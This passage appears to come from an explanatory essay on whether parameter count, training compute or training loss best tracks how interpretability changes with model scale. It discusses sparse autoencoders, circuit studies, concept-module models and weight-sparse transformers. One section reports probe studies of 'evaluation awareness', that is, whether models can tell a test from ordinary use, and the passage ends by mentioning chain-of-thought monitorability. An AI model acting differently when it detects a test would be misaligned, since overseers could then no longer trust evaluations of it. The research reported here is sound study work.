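Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find such combinations, also need more effort on larger models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained them, always with 32 active features at a time, on a series of models that share GPT-4's design and training method but differ in size. Larger subject models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Their scaling exponent was also worse, so enlarging the dictionary by a given factor reduced the error by a smaller proportion.

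The exponent describes how quickly a bigger dictionary reduces the error. Ignoring any error that no dictionary can remove, the relationship is roughly

error = *A* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *n* is the number of features in the dictionary and *A* and *b* are constants for a given subject model. To halve the error, *n* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*b*). With an invented exponent of 0.2, that is 32 times as many features. With an exponent of 0.1, it is 1,024 times as many. A worse exponent therefore means that the extra cost of a large model keeps growing as researchers ask for more accuracy.

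The team trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Replacing those activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though loss recovery was 98.2%.

This result concerns how hard it is to describe a model completely. It doesn't show that any single feature of a large model is harder to understand, and a model that has learned more should need a larger dictionary. Part of the difficulty may also come from the tool. Holding the number of active features at 32 may suit a small model better than a large one that uses more features at once. *AdaptiveK* (2025) varies that number with the complexity of the text and reports better results than a fixed number on subject models of several sizes. Researchers have also built dictionaries for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and *Discovering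 Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites this as evidence that interpretable features are common to large language models. Finding such features in all three families provides little evidence about whether they become easier or harder to interpret as models grow.

Superposition could make larger models either easier or harder to interpret. The 2023 image study was based on the idea that a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, gives the opposite hypothesis, that larger models represent more features and so are more affected by superposition. Which is right depends on whether the number of features or the number of neurons grows faster with model size, and parameter count alone doesn't show that.

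### A trend that changes sign with the method

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) found a rise and a fall in the same models. The study gave language models puzzles in which a single example reveals the rule. In one puzzle, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to double the letters or to add two. Then "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", which fits only adding two. The model has to apply the rule to a new string, and an interpretability method has to identify the example that revealed the rule.

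Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would change the model's answer, tended to do worse on larger models. Asking each model which example had been most informative tended to work better on larger models, most clearly on two of the six tasks. The six models came from three families and had between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

In a 2-billion-parameter model, gradient methods also held steady or improved as the prompt grew from 10 to 100 examples, while the model's own answers got worse.

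However, asking the model is a questionable measure of transparency, because a stronger model can work out which example *ought* to settle the rule, just as a person could, without access to what happened inside the model. The rise may therefore reflect better puzzle-solving. That objection doesn't apply to the decline in the gradient methods, but the decline may reflect the limits of those methods, which failed on several of the tasks at every size.

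### Circuits across sizes

Much circuit research uses small models, and its value for larger ones depends on whether the same mechanisms appear in them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, analysed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models, all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

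The main example was a task in which a sentence introduces John and Mary, then stops just before naming the person John hands a drink to. The model should supply "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The larger models used much the same algorithm, with small differences. The smallest model, at 70 million parameters, never learned the task.

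Circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 across four simple tasks. Larger models have more components to begin with, so a circuit could grow while taking up a smaller share of the network. A larger circuit may be no harder to understand, since its algorithm is nearly the same, but checking every component takes more work.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they acknowledge that harder tasks might show different trends. There is less evidence from larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied standard techniques to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and located the components that pick the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The techniques worked at that size, but the resulting explanation was partial and broke down when the answer labels were random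 letters.

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that design matters more than size. He compared three Pythia models with three from the Qwen2.5 family by removing attention heads, most important first, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many heads he removed for the name task, for continuing a repeated sequence and for recalling facts that every model in the family knows.

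| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives both figures. The gap between Qwen2.5 and Pythia is much larger than any trend within either family, and the trends within Pythia differ from task to task. Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, several attention heads share the same keys and values.

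But the counts are not in quite the same unit, because removing one shared part in these Qwen models can disable six or seven heads at once. The families also differ in training data and method, as Venkatesh says, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design. A task that fails after one removal is fragile, but that doesn't mean we understand it. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for names and facts is in the first layer, where damage could upset many other abilities too.

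Two Pythia results on the name task also seem to conflict because they measure different things. Tigges and colleagues counted the components sufficient to keep 80% of the performance and found larger circuits in larger models. Venkatesh counted the removals sufficient to destroy 80% of the performance and needed five in the smallest model but only two or three in the others. Both results can hold because a large circuit can depend on a few critical heads.

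### Probes within and across families

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal activity. Two studies used probes to detect whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that the signal strengthens with size along a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined 11 models from three families and disputed this. Within Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's accuracy either fluctuated or fell as models grew.

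The later study also found that the signal peaks in later layers of small models and in earlier layers of large ones. A researcher who always probed a late layer could therefore record a decline in readability as models grew, when the signal had only moved to an earlier layer. Probe accuracy is also an awkward measure of interpretability because it depends on both whether the model represents the property and how easily a simple classifier can read it.

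### What the count leaves out

Some models have more than one parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so its active parameters are far fewer than its total. GPT-OSS-120B has roughly 120 billion total parameters but only 5.1 billion active ones. It is larger than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model by total count but smaller than a 7-billion one by active count. The choice of count therefore changes the order of models along the scale axis, which can change the shape of a curve. The count for a weight-sparse model similarly depends on whether weights that are zero are included.

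*Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether active parameter count predicted the faithfulness of 12 reasoning models, as judged by another language model. It explained only 7% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.07). GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9%, while two dense models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. GPT-OSS-120B is smaller than those two models by active parameters but larger by total parameters, so the choice of count changes their order by size.

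Parameter count also doesn't show how a model of fixed size changes during training. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for their 2024 paper, its interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined for the rest of training as accuracy rose. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, individual attention heads lost their roles during training and others took them over. Both models had the same number of parameters before and after these changes.

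Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make a model more capable than its size suggests. It can also make comparisons within a model family harder to interpret. Google distilled the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 but trained the 27-billion version without distillation, so a difference between the 27-billion version and the smaller two could come from size or from training method. Both the puzzle study and the later probe study included Gemma 2 models.

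The parameter count isn't public for many of the most capable models. Atkinson and Feucht say only that GPT-4 is "thought to have" about 1.75 trillion parameters. Outsiders can't plot such a model by parameter count, and they would have to extrapolate a trend very far from models of a few billion parameters to reach it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* calls applying detailed circuit methods to models above 70 billion parameters a continuing challenge.

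### Where the count works well

Parameter count is most useful within a model family whose members differ in little except size. The Pythia models, for example, share a design, a dataset and a training length. If circuits grow from one Pythia model to the next, differences in data or training method can't be the reason. The result supports a limited but testable claim, such as "in this family, the circuit for this task has more components in larger models". Repeating the test in a second family would show whether the claim holds more widely, without having to compare the two families' capabilities.

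Even within the Pythia family, a trend can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of training compute. Every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises in proportion to parameters. The 2.8-billion-parameter model has 40 times the parameters of the 70-million one and took about 40 times the compute, so a trend across the family would look the same on either axis.

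## Is training compute a better axis?

Unlike parameter count, training compute distinguishes between models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. But if interpretability changes with compute, it may still be unclear whether model size or the amount of data is responsible.

### How researchers count it

The rule that training compute is about six times parameters times tokens comes from counting arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

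A fuller count also includes the work of the attention heads. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a study by the company Guide Labs, uses

operations per token = 6*P* + 12*LdN*

where *P* excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary, *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the model and *N* is the length of text it handles at once. For Steerling-8B, the study's largest model, the full count is 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 17% above the simple rule's 6.5 × 10²².

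The simple rule can be much further off for small models. For a model with 85 million parameters, 12 layers, a width of 768 and texts of 4,096 tokens, the first term is 5.1 × 10⁸ operations per token and the second is 4.5 × 10⁸. The rule leaves out the second, which is almost half the total. Plots that show tiny transformers beside large models should therefore use the full count for both.

Training compute is appealing partly because it has grown steadily enough to project. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. If that growth continued until 2030, such models could use roughly 3,000 times as much training compute as today's.

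### What the count misses

The formula describes pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts also takes compute, and the amount can't be estimated from the number of pre-training tokens. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes that there is too little public data on compute used after pre-training to establish a trend. Training compute excludes the compute a trained model uses to reason before it answers.

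Some of the computation that the formula leaves out happens in other models. Steerling-8B's pre-training data contained 1.24 trillion tokens, of which 498 billion were question-and-answer text that a model had generated from web documents. The formula counts the compute used to learn from those tokens but not the compute used to generate them. Distillation raises the same problem. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT while using 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and including BERT's training raises the figure to 103%. DistilBERT's position on the axis therefore changes more than thirtyfold depending on whether BERT's training is counted.

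Better methods and data also let developers train more capable models with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Ranking models by training compute can even place a more capable model below a less capable one. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

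### How fast the requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is a fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds about 1.6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds 16- to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a similar approach and finds between twofold and 400-fold, with a median around tenfold, but describes the method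 as quite unreliable.

Even the lower figures matter for a compute axis. If compute grows fivefold and each operation becomes ten times as effective every year, "effective compute", the product of the two, grows fiftyfold a year. On a log scale, raw compute accounts for only about 41% of that growth. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, the share would be 70% or 29%. A plot of several years of models against raw compute could therefore miss more than half of the progress on its horizontal axis.

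Plotting effective compute instead may not help, because the correction it requires may vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older design for language models, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the paper's estimates for modern models extend the trend across five further factors of ten.

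Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show that the measured gain from better training methods depends on the training scale. In the example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tries the 2026 methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵, the 2025 methods need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Both calculations are correct, but they would place the 2026 model at different points on an effective-compute axis.

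### Falling prices

A better-known figure for AI's falling cost concerns using models, not training them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

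The compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score can fall while training compute stays the same. For example, one model could have 100 billion parameters and be trained on 1 trillion tokens, while another has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion. Both would take 6 × 10²³ operations to train. If they reach the same score with answers of the same length, the second takes about a tenth as much compute to run, because it uses a tenth as many parameters per token.

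Prices also depend on hardware and competition. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these effects by using open models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. That left an efficiency gain of around threefold a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The 13-fold figure is therefore the wrong correction for a training-compute axis.

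### The Guide Labs experiment

Most of these problems shrink when every model follows the same recipe. In the August 2026 study mentioned above, Guide Labs trained four families of models this way: ordinary language models that predict the next token, diffusion models that fill in masked tokens block by block, and a version of each with a built-in "concept module".

Just before the model chooses a token, the module rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of three parts: known concepts, from a library of more than 33,000 that Guide Labs labelled in advance; unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels; and a residual. Because the final step is linear, anyone can calculate exactly how much each part adds to a possible token's score.

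Guide Labs trained each family at four compute budgets spanning about three orders of magnitude. At each budget, it trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every model's compute stayed within 15% of the target. These equal-compute slices show what happens when model size and data change but compute stays nearly constant.

The study scores the two families that have a concept module on four measures:

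- Concept loss is the error in predicting which known concepts appear in a passage. Lower is better.
- Concept independence loss measures the overlap between the known and unknown parts. Lower is better, because overlap makes it unclear which part deserves credit for an output.
- Concept contribution is the fraction of the total push on a token's score that comes from the known and unknown concepts instead of the residual. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1.
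- Known concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5, given by a language model, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its label.

Guide Labs first fitted each measure, *m*, to compute alone:

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A C*^(−*β*)

Here *e* is the value the measure approaches with unlimited compute, *A* sets the initial distance from it, and *β* sets how quickly that distance shrinks. The sign is plus for measures that fall with compute and minus for measures that rise. For concept contribution in the diffusion models, *e* is 1 and *β* is 0.134, so ten times the compute closes about 27% of the remaining distance to 1.

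All four measures improved with compute in both families. But the formula gives every model in an equal-compute slice the same prediction, and the models in a slice did not have the same scores. Guide Labs therefore fitted a second formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*ₚ*P*^(−*α*) + *A*ₜ*D*^(−*β*))

The table shows *R*², the share of the variation between models that each fit explains.

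| Measure | Next-token models: compute | Next-token models: size and data | Diffusion models: compute | Diffusion models: size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.704 | 0.945 | 0.648 | 0.893 |
| Independence | 0.505 | 0.624 | 0.749 | 0.937 |
| Contribution | 0.630 | 0.784 | 0.496 | 0.883 |
| Alignment | 0.557 | 0.926 | 0.637 | 0.933 |

The second formula has five adjustable numbers and the first has three, so it was likely to fit somewhat better anyway. But at equal compute, larger models trained on less text did better on concept loss and independence, while smaller models trained on more text did better on alignment. Concept contribution depended on both model size and the amount of text, and no way of dividing a fixed compute budget between the two was best for all four measures.

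This is a real version of the three-path example. A developer who uses extra compute to train a larger model and one who uses it to train on more data could both report that interpretability improves with compute, but different measures would improve most for each. For these models, two axes, parameters and tokens, are better than a single compute axis.

### Predicting the 8-billion-parameter model

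Guide Labs also used the small diffusion models to predict the scores of Steerling-8B, which has the same concept module. For this test, it left Steerling-8B out of both fits.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

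The compute fit explained the small models better but did not predict the large one better overall. It was slightly closer on concept contribution, but its error on alignment was almost twice as large, and it predicted far more independence than the model had. Its perfect match on concept loss is partly due to rounding, because the study puts the error within 0.0004, which could be a fifth of the value.

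One reason for the poor predictions is that the small models barely constrain *e*. For alignment in the diffusion models, the compute formula levels off at 3.92 and the other formula at 5, the top of the scale. Both use the same data, and the uncertainty range of each includes the other's value, so we can't tell from the sweep whether alignment will stop just below 4 or keep rising to 5.

The actual independence score also depends on when Guide Labs measured it. At the end of pre-training it was 1.907. The table gives the score after "mid-training", a further 150 billion tokens with a different mixture of text and a revised independence penalty. Guide Labs presents this score as better than the compute formula predicted, but the small models behind the prediction were trained without the revised penalty. Compared with 1.907, the compute formula's prediction is off by 0.25 and that of the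 formula for size and data by 1.28. Later training on example conversations raised the score to 2.863, which is worse than either prediction.

The separate terms still describe the models that Guide Labs compared under controlled conditions better than compute alone does, although they are not yet dependable for forecasting. The result from the one large model is not enough reason for researchers to go back to compute alone, because it is a single test and the model's training differed from that of the small models in several ways.

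### Reversals during training

During a single run, the number of parameters stays fixed and compute rises with every token. More compute did not consistently improve interpretability during Steerling-8B's pre-training. Only concept contribution came close to improving throughout, rising from 0.62 to 0.85 after an early dip. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and ended at 3.73. Concept loss fell early, then rose slowly. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third, to a peak of about 2.7.

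The model's ability, as measured by MMLU, peaked around the midpoint of training. Its score then fell by roughly a quarter, while its loss on held-out text held steady.

Guide Labs attributed the fall in MMLU score to its training schedule, which masked more and more of the text until the model could see little of it. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Two further training runs of 10 billion tokens each started from the final pre-trained model, which scored 29.8%. Heavy masking lowered the score to 28.0%, while evenly varied masking raised it to 41.6%.

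The cause of the loss of independence is less certain. The loss coincided with the heavy masking, but the model was also receiving the correct concepts in place of its own predictions less often. Mid-training changed both, along with the penalty itself, so it is unclear from the later improvement which change was responsible. Guide Labs had tested its training choices on 1-billion-parameter models, where the problem did not appear, and a fault that arises only in a longer run can't be predicted from a trend in small models.

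### What the trend covers

The trend applies to models that Guide Labs trained to be interpretable, and three of the four measures are close to the training objectives. Concept loss and independence loss were training penalties, and a third penalty pushed the model to shrink its residual. Larger models with more data usually get better at what developers train them to do, so improvement on these measures is not very surprising. Alignment is more informative because no objective directly rewarded the match between a concept's label and the tokens it promotes.

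A model can also score high and still be hard to understand. Concept contribution fully counts the unknown concepts, which have no labels during training. Guide Labs notes that a model with no residual would score 1 by construction. None of the four measures tests whether people can use the concepts to predict what the model will do.

Guide Labs tried to steer a late pre-training checkpoint by adding a concept's direction to its internal state, with poor results. The concept appeared more strongly in the output than when the model was prompted for it, but text quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 2. About a third of the less common concepts never activated at any steering strength. Extra training on steering later improved the results.

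The smallest models may exaggerate the trend. The concept library is the same size at every scale, so the module makes up about 89% of a model at the 10-million-parameter scale but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The study acknowledges that this handicaps the smallest models and makes loss appear to improve too steeply with compute. The handicap could also steepen the interpretability trends, especially for the two measures that follow model size.

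Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity. The company reports the failed steering test and the reversals during training, which makes the study easier to assess, but no other group has repeated the sweep yet.

The study doesn't show whether ordinary models, those without the concept module, become more interpretable with scale. Guide Labs trained two families of such models but compared only their loss, because the four interpretability measures need the module. Those families already vary size and data at equal compute, so applying one fixed interpretability tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to all of the models would show whether they become more interpretable with scale, and whether size or data is responsible.

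## Does training loss track what a model has learned?

Training loss measures the result of training, so it reflects improvements in data and methods that a compute count leaves out. It also falls fairly smoothly during training and can distinguish between tiny models that all score at chance on a benchmark.

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested how well loss predicts ability in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and ran 12 benchmarks on versions saved during training. Versions with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training text, showed largely the same relationship between loss and score.

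On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On an MMLU axis, every model with a higher loss would be placed at about 25%, the score for guessing between four options. But scores on easier benchmarks had been improving from the start, so those models did differ in ability. A loss axis distinguishes them, which is useful because much circuit research involves small models.

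The threshold also shows that equal drops in loss do not always bring equal gains in ability. MMLU scores did not change when loss fell from 2.4 to 2.3, but they rose when it fell from 2.2 to 2.1. Other researchers had blamed such thresholds on all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark. They measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold.

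### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues compared weight-sparse and dense transformers, measuring capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by circuit size on 20 Python tasks. They made models sparse by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

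The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The gap was much the same whether the circuits had to do the tasks well or only roughly. Deleting only a task's circuit from the model severely damaged performance on that task, which is evidence that the circuit was necessary for it.

The study also found that circuits can grow or shrink as loss falls, depending on what lowers it:

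| Change to a sparse model | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More nonzero weights, same total size | Falls | Grow |
| Greater total size, same number of nonzero weights | Falls | Shrink |
| More training tokens | Falls | Usually grow |

Increasing total size helps because the same number of nonzero weights can go in more places, with fewer per neuron. Gao and colleagues increased it by making the models wider. A plot of circuit size against loss could therefore slope either way, depending on how the models differ.

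A second interpretability measure gave partly different results from the first. Gao and colleagues replaced each feature's strength with one of two values, roughly "on" and "off", and measured how much task performance fell. A feature that still works after this change is simpler to explain, since its exact strength doesn't matter. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though their circuits were larger. But the results were noisy, and some features with three or more meaningful levels still seemed understandable.

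All of these models are small. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Even if the method scales, explanations of complex behaviour would involve extremely large circuits. Gao and colleagues also think more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### Why the comparison needs equal loss

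If the sparse model had a higher loss than the dense one, its circuits might be smaller just because it had learned less. Matching the models on loss makes that explanation much less plausible, so sparsity is the likely cause.

If the sparse and dense models had been matched on compute instead, any difference in circuit size could have come from either density or capability. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability, so a dense model trained with the same compute would have a much lower loss. A plot of interpretability against compute would also place the sparse model two to three orders of magnitude to the right of an equally capable dense model. Interpretability would then appear to rise with compute, even though the sparse design caused the difference.

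Much of the extra compute is needed because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore think training frontier models this way is infeasible. Their result shows that design can change interpretability at a given capability, but we can't use it to predict how interpretable the dense models that companies build will be.

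### Follow-up studies

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made another comparison at equal loss, using a different kind of sparsity. Their model keeps its weights but allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) to be active at once. They trained it on short children's stories, then scored written explanations of 100 randomly chosen neurons, much as described earlier. A language model used each explanation to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron, and the score measured how well it did. Guessing would score 0.5.

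| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scored far higher than the dense model of equal loss. Width explains little of the gap, because a dense model as wide as the sparse one scored only 0.667. But the sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model of equal loss, so a complete account of it would need eight times as many descriptions.

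Korznikov and colleagues also trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the width of the MLP layers relative to the narrowest model and *K* is the number of active neurons. By this formula, a developer who cuts the active neurons from 64 to 8 can keep the loss constant by making the layers about 2.3 times as wide. That is a modest price, though so far only five-layer models trained on children's stories support the estimate.

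A replication of the weight-sparse result, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), raised doubts about circuit size as a measure. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though the difference was less clear on one of the three language tasks. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning the model still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

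The pruning method can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't normally do. In another test, Drori pruned a model using only sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, which the full model got right 81% of the time. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activity, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori criticizes the pruning, not sparse training, but the 16-fold difference needs checking with a better pruning method.

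*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids pruning by explaining one weight at a time. A language model writes a short rule for when a weight matters, and the weight counts as interpretable if the rule reliably works on new text. By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in a model from Gao and colleagues, 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model, and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text, but the study didn't match them on loss.

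Other work tries to apply sparse circuits to existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they altered the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to extract circuits from a dense model's own weights, because training a separate sparse model takes so much compute.

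### Converting loss into compute

It is hard to tell whether a given difference in loss is large. Gao and colleagues (2024) therefore measured GPT-4's loss with a sparse autoencoder inserted, then estimated the compute needed to train a model to the same loss. This was 10% of GPT-4's training compute, although loss recovery was 98.2%.

A simple scaling law shows how both figures can be right. Suppose that loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.06), where *C* is training compute. If something multiplies a model's loss by *r*, the equivalent compute is *r*^(−1/0.06) times the original:

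| Increase in loss | Equivalent share of the original compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 10% |

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A 1% increase in loss is equivalent to using about 15% less compute, and cutting compute to a tenth raises loss by about 15%.

In an invented example, a model has a loss of 1.20. Inserting an autoencoder raises the loss to 1.38, which is about 15% higher and equivalent to training the model with a tenth of the compute. Deleting the activity that the autoencoder reconstructs raises the loss to 11.20. The autoencoder therefore avoids 9.82 of the 10 points that deletion adds, for a recovery score of 98.2%. The score is high because deletion does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

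The conversion depends on the assumed scaling law. Many such laws include a floor, which is loss that no amount of training can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose half of the invented model's loss is floor and the other half shrinks as *C*^(−0.06). The same rise from 1.20 to 1.38 would then correspond to training with about 1% of the compute instead of 10%. Anyone who reports a loss gap in terms of compute should therefore also report the scaling law used, preferably one fitted to models from the same family.

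The conversion also matches models only on loss. GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted may not have the same abilities as a model trained from scratch with a tenth of the compute, because the reconstruction could damage some abilities much more than others.

### When losses are not comparable

A model's loss depends on the text it is tested on. *Individual Parameters* measured the loss of one of the weight-sparse coding models on three kinds of text and found 2.34 on Python code, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. A plot that used a different test text for each model could therefore put the models badly out of order.

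Loss is an average per token, so it also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 2.0 per token, for a total of 500. Another divides the same passage into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 2.4 per token, for a total of 480. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token. Loss per character, which is 0.50 for the first model and 0.48 for the second, ranks them correctly. Du and colleagues similarly suggest testing models on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

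Training loss is harder to use for diffusion language models because researchers usually can't calculate it exactly. A next-token model gives a probability for each token in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. A diffusion model can arrive at the same text by many routes, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is usually impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound on the loss instead. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains that the gap between the bound and the true loss varies between types of model and is generally too hard to compute. A model with a bound of 2.6 could therefore have a true loss of 2.3, which is lower than the true loss of 2.4 for a model with a bound of 2.5.

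Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, conclude that loss-based measures are informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead across families. They trained several types of language model with 1.7 billion parameters. One diffusion model, which can revise each token repeatedly, did worse than the next-token model on the usual loss-based measure, but did better than it on GSM8K after further training on mathematics.

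*DUEL* (2026) replaces the bound with an exact calculation for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. This removes one obstacle to comparison, but the paper does not report a gap between the 8-billion-parameter models LLaDA and Llama 3, because they differ in training data and compute. Guide Labs trained its families of next-token and diffusion models with a shared recipe, so an exact calculation would be more useful for comparing them.

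Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can raise scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. A researcher could measure the model's loss on ordinary text again after this tuning, but later training usually aims at something other than predicting such text. This limits the use of loss in studies of chain-of-thought monitorability, since reasoning models get much of their skill from later training.

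### Equal loss with unequal ability

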